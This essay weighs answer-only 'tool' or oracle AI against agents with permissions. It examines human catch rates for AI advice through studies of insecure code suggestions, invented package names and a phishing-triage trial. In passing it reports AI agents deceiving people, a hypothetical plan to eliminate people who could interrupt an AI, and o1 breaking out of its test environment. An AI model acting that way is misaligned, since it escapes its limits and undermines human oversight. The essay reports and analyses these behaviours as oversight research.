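Tighter permissions limit the damage an AI agent can do. The strictest version gives the AI no permissions, so it only answers questions and people act on the answers they accept. The idea is older than today's coding agents. Its early advocates and critics were thinking of machines far more intelligent than people, but most of their arguments also apply to an assistant that helps run a server.

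### Tool AI, oracle AI and Scientist AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called his version of the proposal "tool AI". He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared a highly intelligent machine would pursue goals harmful to people. He thought the group had assumed without argument that such a machine would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

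Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool AI as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool AI shows the user A, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that also score well. Most software already separates calculation from execution, so Karnofsky expected that programmers could do the same with a very capable AI. He thought this would keep most of the AI's usefulness without giving it a goal of its own that it could advance by misleading anyone.

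The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several AI designs in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarises in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who plans to isolate a genie from the world might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions, which is an argument for oracles. But he thought that each type could more or less imitate the others, and that how they rank on safety was less obvious than it looks.

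An oracle may have goals but be restricted by its designers to answering questions. Karnofsky's tool AI has no goals, but Bostrom doubted that a powerful one would stay that way. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his argument that software able to replace an agent would need a very powerful search for solutions, and that agent-like behaviour could arise from the search without anyone planning it. The search might produce a plan that starts by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. If agent-like behaviour was going to arise anyway, he thought it would be better to build an agent deliberately, because its programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its output.

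Karnofsky later lost some confidence in his proposal. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its behaviour, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He also thought modern machine learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its output. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

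The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part produces theories to explain observations, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues recommend this design as a precaution, because experiments have already shown AI agents deceiving people and pursuing goals that their operators never specified.

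The team also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents that other developers build anyway. This goes beyond giving advice, because if a program blocks every step that Scientist AI rates as too dangerous, no person decides whether to act on the rating. A needless block will usually do less harm than a wrong deletion, but if Scientist AI underestimates a danger, the agent goes ahead.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more sceptical. It argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wishing for them, since training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it act more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a reason to doubt that a model will stay within its task, but it is weaker evidence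 about a model that can only produce text for a person to read, because o1 could act on a computer.

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "agent" for two properties, which Grace separates in her notes. Goal-directedness is the extent to which an AI acts on preferences, and oversight is how much continuing say people have in what it does. An answer-only rule gives people a say but doesn't determine whether the AI has goals. The incidents at Meta and Amazon can be explained without supposing that the AI had goals, and an outdated wiki page and a trusting engineer are enough to explain one of them.

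### Why the line between advice and action blurs

Advice affects the world through the people who follow it. Branwen argues this against Karnofsky using Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. So many drivers follow its suggestions that the suggestions change the traffic the app is meant to predict. If it sends every driver down the same quiet street, a route that looked best for each of them can leave all of them worse off. This argument is conceptual, since advice that nobody follows has no use. How strongly it applies depends on the catch rate. If people carry out every answer, advising differs from acting only in the delay and the limits of what those people can do.

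Good answers may also require actions. An assistant can only guess what is filling a server's disk until it lists the directories, and it may also need to search the web or run test code. Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs, because a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what data to collect and how long to work on a problem. His short proof is that an agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match any tool AI where other actions are useless and beat it where they help, provided it has enough data to learn which situation it is in.

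The proof is about performance and doesn't show which system is safer. Many of Branwen's examples are steps inside the model or its training, such as concentrating on one part of an image. A system could take all these steps and still only give advice, because nothing outside the conversation changes until a person acts.

An AI that only answers still needs information, but its designers can choose how it gets it. An engineer can paste in a list of directory sizes, or give the assistant an account that can read files but not change them. Karnofsky allowed for something similar, in which a tool AI could have a small, predetermined set of safe actions for collecting data and would have to explain any request for more. Some risk remains, since a web search can reveal confidential details and test code can do damage if it runs on the wrong machine.

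Users also have an incentive to connect an AI's output directly to execution, because it saves time. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described doing this routinely. They first write a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, they let it act with as little human input as possible. They added that learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) observed that most software acts without asking permission, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix.

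Branwen explains the pressure with Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part takes up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, faster software can never make the whole system more than twice as fast. The same reasoning applies to a two-minute check of a proposed repair. Skipping the check shortens the job by 9% if the diagnosis takes 20 minutes, but makes the job 13 times as fast if the diagnosis takes ten seconds. A faster AI therefore makes the person seem like more of an obstacle, even though the check still takes only two minutes.

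Those two minutes matter a great deal to a trading firm and much less to an engineer who cleans up a disk once a month. Failures can also lead companies to add human checks, as when the Kiro outage led Amazon to require peer review. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the adoption of agents, and he lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialised tool AI will win out economically.

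An AI that only answers questions can recommend that it be given the power to act, even if it has no bad intentions. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that a good plan makes effective use of the available resources, and the AI is one of them. For example, an assistant asked how to keep a disk from filling up might honestly answer that it should delete old files itself every night, and this may be the best answer.

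Finally, a recommended plan already contains the choice of what to do. This argument is conceptual and follows from Karnofsky's two sets of instructions, which both include the step that selects the action A. A person who approves A without considering anything else contributes only the execution. A commenter in the forum thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* made the point with a joke in which a program works out how to bring about peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left.

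Karnofsky has a partial answer, because his tool AI would also display the likely consequences and the alternatives. For the full disk, it might show that deleting old logs frees 40 gigabytes but loses the logs permanently, compressing them frees 30 and loses nothing, and a larger disk costs money. The engineer would then have a real choice. A command in a chat window without this information is far less than Karnofsky asked for, and is closer to his agent with a person typing the commands.

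### What an answer-only system protects

The best argument for building AI that only answers is that people can check its advice before it has any effect. They can ask a colleague, look up the documentation or try a suggested command on a copy of the system. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. *From Superinelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists this among the advantages of oracles (AIs that only answer questions), since it makes even an untrustworthy oracle useful. The operator could also ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers.

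Other answers are nearly impossible to check. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could justify advice to move a pawn only with a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. A summary would be shorter, but it could leave out the detail that matters. Grace similarly argues that a preview of an AI's plans helps only if the AI knows that some feature of the plan might bother people. An assistant that doesn't know a company has to keep certain files will not warn that its command deletes them.

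An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Karnofsky's design calculates the answer and then reports it, and the post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* treats this separation as typical of a tool. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, and developers often train it on people's ratings of its text. According to Branwen, raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong. Such training can favour explanations that sound right even if nobody intends to deceive.

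Advice also takes effect only as fast as a person acts on it, which gives people time to notice a mistake before it spreads. Suppose an engineer runs a faulty command on one server every five minutes, and a colleague notices missing files after half an hour. The damage stops at about six servers, whereas an agent with access to all 200 of the company's servers could have run the command on every one in the first minute. The delay helps even if the engineer never reads the command, as long as somebody notices the result and the servers damaged by then were not critical.

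An answer-only system also has no permissions of its own. An attacker who tricks it into recommending a deletion still needs someone with permission to delete things to follow the recommendation. If that person does, the command runs with their permissions, as happened at Meta. The system is therefore only as restricted as the people who use it. According to the notes on Bostrom's book, an oracle gives limited protection against foolish use by its operator.

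The defence thus depends on a condition: somebody who is able to judge the advice has to judge it. The catch rate can be split accordingly:

c = a × j

Here *a* is the share of wrong answers that the person could recognise by checking, and *j* is the share of those that they check. With invented figures of 60% and 50%, the catch rate is 30%. Checking every answer would raise it only to 60%, because the person would not recognise the other 40% of wrong answers even after checking them. A reminder to be careful can at most improve *j*, since improving *a* takes training, better information or a different person.

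Whether a person is skilled enough to improve on a machine's answers also depends on how good the machine is. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the programs suggested. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Once a person spoils good answers more often than they correct bad ones, removing the person improves the results. However, chess has fixed rules and the program has complete information about the board, whereas an engineer often knows things about the company that nobody has written down for the AI to read.

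### One request in five settings

Suppose that the old log files on the full disk include audit records that the company must keep for a year, but the AI doesn't know this. Its preferred remedy is a command that deletes every file in the log directory and its subdirectories that has not changed for more than 30 days:

`find /var/log -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

How much the engineer can see and stop depends on how the product connects this choice to the server.

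| Setting | What the engineer can see | What the engineer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The diagnosis and general advice about old logs | Everything, since there is no command yet |
| Suggested command | The exact command before it runs | The whole deletion or any part of it |
| Command awaiting one click | The command and whatever else the prompt shows | The deletion, by refusing it |
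| Automatic execution with a log | A record of the command after it has run | Later deletions, but probably not this one |
| Unattended execution | Nothing, unless they look or something breaks | Only what limits set in advance will block |

If the AI only gives an explanation, the engineer has to decide which files to delete and how old they should be. They will probably look through the directory first and may notice the audit records there. They could still make the same mistake, but it would result from their own decision.

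An engineer given a suggested command can delete files without first looking at which ones it matches, although checking is easy. Without the final `-delete`, the command only lists the matching files, and the audit records would be among them. But the engineer has to know enough about the command to try this, and enough about the company's rules to see why the records matter.

The one-click version shows the same text as the version that requires pasting the command, and gives the same chance to refuse. Its main drawback is that the button runs the command as it stands, so anyone who wants to see the list of files first has to leave the prompt and open a terminal. A designer could fix this by putting the files and their total size in the prompt. One click would then be safer than pasting a bare command, despite taking less effort, because the engineer would see the files before approving.

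If the AI deletes files automatically, the engineer can review the decision only afterwards. The log lets them correct the rule before it runs on another server, and restore the files if there is a backup. The log helps much less if it records only the command, because then nobody knows which files are gone. The AI could instead move old files to a holding area for a week, which would make mistakes reversible. The holding area would have to be on another disk, or the move would free no space.

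In the unattended setting, the AI runs the command on any server whose disk usage passes 90%. Each run frees space, so anyone who looks only at disk usage will think the command is working well. The engineer may not learn that audit records are missing until an auditor asks for them months later. Running the AI under an account that can't delete audit records would have prevented the loss. The same restriction would have prevented it in the other four settings too, provided that it also applied to the engineer's own account.

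## Code suggestions: insecure code and packages that do not exist

Code that an AI assistant suggests is advice until a developer keeps it and runs the program. A bad deletion command does its damage at once, so somebody usually notices, but insecure code is harder to spot because it normally works. A developer who tests only whether people can log in will not see a security flaw in the login page, and the page may serve customers for years before an attacker finds the flaw.

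Many studies of such code measure only how often the model is wrong (*e* in the earlier formula), not how often people stop the mistake (the catch rate, *c*). In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, more than 70% of the working code that the agents wrote had exploitable vulnerabilities. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes another benchmark, BaxBench, whose test attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. No developer had a chance to reject or repair this code, so neither figure measures how much of it would have reached a live system.

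Comparing suggested code with published code does not show how often developers catch insecure suggestions. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises one study of each kind. Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of the suggestions they got from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Fu and colleagues found them in about 30% of the snippets that developers using Copilot and two similar tools had put into public projects. The difference may come from the tasks rather than from developers catching flaws, because Pearce's team chose programming situations in which dangerous mistakes are likely, while the published snippets came from ordinary work. A fair comparison needs developers with and without an assistant to do the same tasks.

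### Perry and colleagues: less secure code, more confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant and 14 to work without one. About 85% of the participants were students, and the rest wrote code professionally. The assistant used codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, so the results don't describe current tools. Those with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and copied whatever they wanted into their own code. All participants could search the web, knew the problems were related to security, and had up to two hours.

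The team set six problems but dropped one because its wording was too vague. Two raters judged the answers to the other five.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
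| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the encryption task, people with the assistant more often used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. On the directory task, the assistant typically wrote code that checked whether a file's path began with the permitted directory's name. A symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, can pass this check because it is inside the permitted directory, yet lead to a file outside it. Some people who got this right found the proper method by searching the web, which the assisted group may have done less. The C task went differently because the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. None of the assisted group's secure answers to that task was fully correct.

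The 3% and 21% on the signing task are one of 33 people in the assisted group and three of 14 in the unassisted group, where each person counts for seven percentage points. Partly secure answers to that task were about equally common in both groups (61% and 64%). The assisted group had a much larger share of answers that the raters could not judge or that did not run (36% against 14%).

One of the database results is doubtful because the paper's text and results table disagree. According to the text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the unassisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. That difference has a p-value of 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 4% of the time. But the table lists 21% of the unassisted answers as insecure, which the paper defines for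 this task as open to SQL injection. If the table is right, three unassisted people made the mistake instead of one, and the difference is not statistically significant.

The evidence is also weaker after adjusting for security classes, student status and programming experience. With all five tasks pooled, the assistant's effect has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the individual tasks, only encryption has a p-value below 0.05 (0.018), and that is still above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the team used because it ran several tests. The estimated effect has the same direction in four of the five tasks, so a real effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

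On every task, however, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than people without it did. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the results table shows only two unassisted people with insecure answers to that task, so the comparison is weak. One participant, unsure about a detail of an encryption key, said "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another added a missing line to make the assistant's code run, wrote tests that it passed and submitted it. The tests checked that the code signed messages but not that the signatures were secure.

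People who distrusted the assistant did better. On the directory task, participants who gave secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, while those who gave insecure answers rated it at 4.0. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, or people who already knew the subject may have recognized poor suggestions. The copying figures fit either explanation. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs and those without it copied 25%, though the two groups hardly differed on the signing task. Because people made 4.6 requests per task on average, someone who copied a fifth of the outputs may still have taken the whole answer from the assistant.

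### Sandoval and colleagues: a much smaller effect

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, with 11 functions, over two weeks. Half saw suggestions in grey text as they typed, which they could accept with a single key. The suggestions came from code-cushman-001, another early OpenAI model, which the team chose for its speed. Three of the researchers then recorded every security weakness in the code without knowing which group had written it.

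Sandoval and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative, rather than the more usual test of whether two groups differ. They wanted to rule out that the assisted group's rate of severe weaknesses per line of code was over 10% higher than the other group's. They could do so for functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a working program (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group's average rate was lower, by up to 22%. The 10% limit is borrowed from medicine, and the team acknowledges that the choice is subjective.

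Measuring weaknesses per line favours a tool that helps people write more lines. The assisted group averaged 2.21 severe weaknesses per compiling function, against 2.09 for the unassisted group. It also finished 204 functions against 139, so its code contained 451 severe weaknesses against 290, an increase of 56%. In the earlier formula, *N* rose while the error rate hardly changed. Whether the increase is a loss depends on whether somebody would have had to write the functions that the unassisted group didn't finish. If so, those functions would probably have had about as many weaknesses.

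The team traced the origin of each of the 564 weaknesses in the assisted group's code. Students had typed 63% of the weaknesses and 60% of the code. The rest came from suggestions they had accepted, with or without changes. The assistant's code was therefore about as flawed as the students' own. That alone could explain the small effect, because replacing one's own code with equally flawed code changes little even if nobody checks it. The result is reassuring about the assistant's effect on the code, but it does not show whether students caught the assistant's mistakes.

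The researchers searched the saved versions of the code for a bug in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. The final files of 24 students contained this bug, and in 17 of those cases it had first appeared in a suggestion. Together, these students saw 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53, or 23%. They did not necessarily notice the bug in the other 77%, because suggestions appeared whenever a student paused, and anyone who kept typing rejected them, often without reading them. The figures also leave out students who avoided the bug.

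The two experiments contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in security on their only C task. Their clearest differences came from encryption, file paths and databases, where a secure answer depends on knowing one particular rule that an unassisted person can find in the documentation. Sandoval's students had to manage memory in C, which is notoriously difficult, and they did it badly with or without help. They also had two weeks instead of two hours, and a set of ready-made tests. Perry's team counted secure answers and looked for harm, while Sandoval's team counted weaknesses per line and tried to rule out harm above a set limit. With groups this small, an assistant that makes code moderately less secure could produce both results.

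### Experiments with later assistants

Two controlled experiments published in 2026 used newer models, and neither replicated the finding that people with an assistant write less secure code. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers, most of them freelancers or employed in industry. They asked everyone to build a small web application with user accounts and to pay attention to security. A third of the developers used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each common vulnerability it avoided.

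The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but they point in the opposite direction to Perry's. Almost all of the apparent gain came from fewer cases of two well-known problems. Insecure password storage fell from 40% of developers without AI to 19% of those with Gemini, and SQL injection fell from 21% to about 10%. About 95% of the programs in every group lacked protection against forged requests, in which another website makes a user's browser send a command. Developers with more programming experience scored somewhat better, and several of them described checking Gemini's output against what they knew. Participants estimated that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions, but the researchers saw only the finished code and could not tell whether the rejected suggestions were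 the bad ones.

Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers do two Java tasks, one with Copilot (then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model) and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other, harder task was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers got the program to work with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes instead of 62. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had announced that they would assess security.

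Every participant failed the overall security test, so this experiment could not have shown that Copilot makes a secure solution less likely. The kinds of mistake also did not differ significantly between participants with and without Copilot. But Copilot doubled the number of working programs for the Gmail task, and all of them were insecure. An insecure program can expose someone's email only if it runs, so a tool that improves only functionality can increase the amount of insecure software in use.

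The developers mostly did not know that their code was insecure. Across both tasks, they acknowledged this for eight of the 44 solutions written without Copilot and three of the 44 written with it. This difference resembles Perry's finding about confidence but is not statistically significant. Only two people deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One asked for a security review, received useful recommendations and finished the task without acting on them. The other asked Copilot to check its own code, and it corrected a setting that would have accepted any server's certificate, genuine or not.

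Other studies have had mixed results. *HiLDe* (2025), which tests a different design for coding assistants, cites several earlier studies as confirming Perry's result. But Jost and colleagues describe a study by Asare and colleagues in which 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with Copilot on the harder of two problems and did no differently on the easier one. Jost and colleagues also describe an experiment by Oh and colleagues that comes closer to measuring whether people stop bad advice. Among 30 professional developers, those whose tool the researchers had manipulated to give insecure suggestions were more likely to write insecure code. An assistant's effect on security thus seems to depend heavily on how good its suggestions are, as one would expect if people catch only some of the bad ones.

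None of these experiments tests a coding agent that writes most of a program. *SWE-chat* (2026) offers observational evidence from real users, based on automatic scans of code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). "Vibe-coded" commits, in which people leave the writing to the agent, added 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. Commits written by people alone added 0.12, and those written by a person and an agent together added 0.15. The small difference between the last two figures could mean that an involved developer catches most of the agent's extra mistakes, or that people stay involved when the code matters and let the agent write prototypes alone. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss flaws, perhaps at different rates for agent-written and human-written code.

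*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 software engineers, suggests why involvement might matter. Engineers who used assistants tended to think about security when reviewing code, while engineers who write the code themselves have to think about security as they go. A reviewer can easily judge the code that is there but has to remember to check for protections that nobody wrote, such as the defence against forged requests.

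### Watching developers accept suggestions

Finished code does not record why a developer accepted a suggestion, so for *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. The developers thought aloud while using whichever AI tools they liked, and the researchers later interviewed them about their choices. With a cognitive psychologist, the team had grouped 90 known biases into 15 categories. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or asking the AI a question, and discussed which categories applied to each.

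The team judged 983 of the 2,013 actions (49%) to be biased. The rate was 56% for actions that involved an AI tool (456 of 808) and 44% for the rest (527 of 1,205). The paper's abstract gives 56% as the share of biased actions that involved AI, but by the team's counts that share is 46%. The most common category among the AI-related actions was instant gratification, at 19%. In one example, a student copied in styling code he was "not sure" would work, and it broke his page.

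The team places automation bias in a category called suggester preference, which covers favouring an automated source's suggestions without evidence that they are better. It accounted for 102 AI-related actions, or 13%, across ten of the 14 developers. One professional who did not want to deal with HTML pasted in ChatGPT's code without reading it. When it failed, he turned to a second assistant and pasted in its answers the same way until one ran without errors. As in Perry's experiment, he accepted the code because it ran.

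Observation of this kind can show that such behaviour occurs in real work and describe it in detail. It cannot show how often the behaviour leads to a wrong result, because the researchers labelled the thinking behind each action and not the quality of the code. Their closest measure was the number of actions that developers later undid or discarded. Developers reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and 29.5% of all AI-related actions, so the label was almost no help in predicting which actions they would reverse. Biased choices may often turn out well, or the hour of observation may have been too short for problems to appear. The categories may also be too broad. For example, the category for treating an AI as though it were human includes thanking it.

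The study also does not show that AI tools cause bias, because the developers chose when to use AI and may have turned to it when they were tired or knew little about the problem. The statistical test treats the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people and often followed from one another. A separate survey asked 22 developers how often they thought others behaved in these ways. Most of them considered eight of the categories common, but the survey did not measure how developers actually behave.

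### Packages that do not exist

An invented package name is at first easier to catch than insecure code. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers download by name from a public registry, usually with a one-line command. Language models sometimes recommend packages that no one has ever published. If a developer tries to install one, the command fails because the registry has no package by that name. The developer loses a minute, but the mistake goes no further, even if they never thought to check.

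The risk arises once a stranger registers the invented name. The same command then succeeds, and the developer's computer downloads whatever the stranger put there and may run it with the developer's permissions. The stranger doesn't need to break into anything or contact the developer. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes a technical defence, points out that attackers can look for names that popular models invent repeatedly. Registration also defeats the simplest check, looking up whether the package exists, so the developer has to notice that it is very new or that nobody they know uses it.

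Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) made one of the main measurements of how often models invent package names. According to *PackMonitor*, they tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which studies the same problem in Rust, reports that this study and another by Krishna and colleagues both found that the problem is prevalent and that its rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

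*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives more recent figures for Python. Across eight models at their ordinary settings, an average of 24.7% of recommended packages did not exist. Letting the models draw on retrieved information before answering reduced the average to 11.5%. In the full experiment, which covered more than these Python figures, a small version of the open model Qwen made about 101,000 recommendations, 48% of them for packages that did not exist. These rates should not be applied to the leading commercial models of 2026, which are far larger than the small Qwen model.

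Counting every name missing from the registry as invented overstates the error rate, because the registry does not list many real modules that come with Python and don't need to be downloaded. In this test, that method would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

All of these percentages describe the model. The number of harmful installations depends on three further quantities:

harmful installations = R × h × s × u

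Here R is the number of packages that models recommend, h is the share of those recommendations that are invented, s is the share of the invented ones whose names an attacker has since registered, and u is the share of the registered ones that developers install. Suppose, hypothetically, that models make 10,000 recommendations and 5% of them are invented. If attackers have registered the names in 2% of those 500 cases, and developers install the package in half of the resulting 10, there are five harmful installations. A 5% invention rate therefore does not mean that 5% of developers run an attacker's code, though s could rise sharply if an attacker registered even one name that models often invent.

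There is much less evidence about u, the share of developers who run the install command after receiving the recommendation. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites the security researcher Lanyado, who found that developers do install invented packages once someone has registered them. So u is above zero, but this finding doesn't show how large it is. Download counts would not be enough to measure it, because automated systems also download new packages, for instance to copy or scan them. A proper estimate would require data on how many developers received the recommendation and how many of them then ran the command.

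Coding agents change whose decision u measures. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy in coding tools. At the second lowest, a person decides whether to copy each fragment of code into the project and would have to type the installation command. Two levels higher, the agent can install packages while a person supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. If people approve an installation more readily than they would type the command, a model that invents package names equally often at both levels is more dangerous at the higher one. At the next level up, nobody approves the installation.

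## Phishing triage: a randomised trial with 167 security analysts

To measure a catch rate, a researcher has to know which advice is wrong before anyone follows it. Researchers in most of the coding experiments did not know this, but in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) planted wrong verdicts among emails that experts had already classified.

A phishing email imitates a message from a bank, a colleague or a software company to get the reader to give up a password or open a harmful file. Many companies let employees report suspicious emails to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews security alerts. The SOC sorts the reports, a process called triage. Most reported emails are harmless. A false positive, a harmless email judged malicious, leads to an unnecessary investigation. A false negative, a malicious email judged harmless, leaves an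 attack in place and may reassure the employee who was right to report it.

### The trial

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's Phishing Triage Agent, an AI agent that reads each reported email and gives a verdict with a short reason. He recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and reason |
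|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Not shown |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Not shown |
| Aware | 56 | Same as the blind group | Shown |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching a plausible reason to each. For example, he marked a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 as safe, using the reason the agent had given for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

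Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had correctly flagged four as malicious and correctly cleared 19 as harmless. The other two were a planted false negative and a planted false positive. The agent was therefore right in four of its five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of its 20 "not malicious" verdicts. Bono told the aware group that "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct.

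For each email, the analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the text, the links, images of the pages behind the links and sanitised attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Bono ranked the analysts on points and on speed, multiplied the two percentiles and paid them according to the product. The top tenth received $85, and those outside the top 30% received $35 if they had worked in good faith.

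### The gains and the conditions behind them

The main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that analysts never see the emails the agent has cleared, that the agent makes no mistakes, and that 12% of reports are malicious, as in the original sample. The aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards how productive they would have been with only the flagged ones. If 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts are right, the gain falls to 5.0 times. If, in addition, 20% of reports are malicious, it falls to 3.1 times.

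Bono compares the aware and blind groups and attributes 83% of the gain to having fewer emails to read and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons. In the original sample, an analyst without the agent has to read between eight and nine emails for every malicious one. A perfect filter would leave only the malicious ones.

His formula for the analysts' productivity with the agent is:

true positives per minute = π × α / T

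Here π is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, α is the share of those that the analyst confirms, and T is the average time per flagged email. The measure leaves out the agent's recall, which is the share of all malicious emails that it flags. An agent that missed half of all malicious emails would score as well as one that missed none, if its flags were equally reliable. The measure is useful for deciding how to spend analysts' time, but not for judging whether the filter is safe.

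The second result concerns accuracy. Precision is the share of emails judged malicious that really are, and the F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The control group had an F1 score of 0.53 and the aware group 0.93, which Bono reports as an improvement of 77%. The calculation again leaves out the cleared emails and assumes a perfect agent, so every email that reaches an analyst is malicious. False positives are therefore impossible, and precision is always 1.00. The agent alone would have scored 1.00, and the analysts lowered the score by rejecting 12% of the real attacks it had flagged.

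The agent had 80% precision and recall, so its F1 score would have been 0.80 on its own. The aware group scored 0.77. The group's recall was 0.70, against 0.79 for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience. The trial is good evidence that analysts classify more accurately with the agent than without it, but not that they improved on the agent, at least by F1, which gives missed attacks no extra weight.

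### How analysts treated the agent's mistakes

For the behaviour of analysts who do see cleared emails, Bono compared the aware and control groups across the whole queue.

| Email | Analyst's judgement | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
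| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The control group caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 54% in the aware group. The agent's verdict therefore appears to have reduced detections by about a third. These misses resemble the omission errors made by Skitka's students, except that here the agent also stated that the email was safe.

On false alarms, the aware group's error rate was only six percentage points higher (p = 0.57). Bono concludes that analysts do not accept "malicious" verdicts without question. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one false alarm. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval from 13 points lower to 25 points higher, so a substantial effect is still possible. Bono also reports that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. However, the table behind this figure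 mixes units, and the aware group saw most of its malicious emails first, when analysts may have worked more slowly because the task was new.

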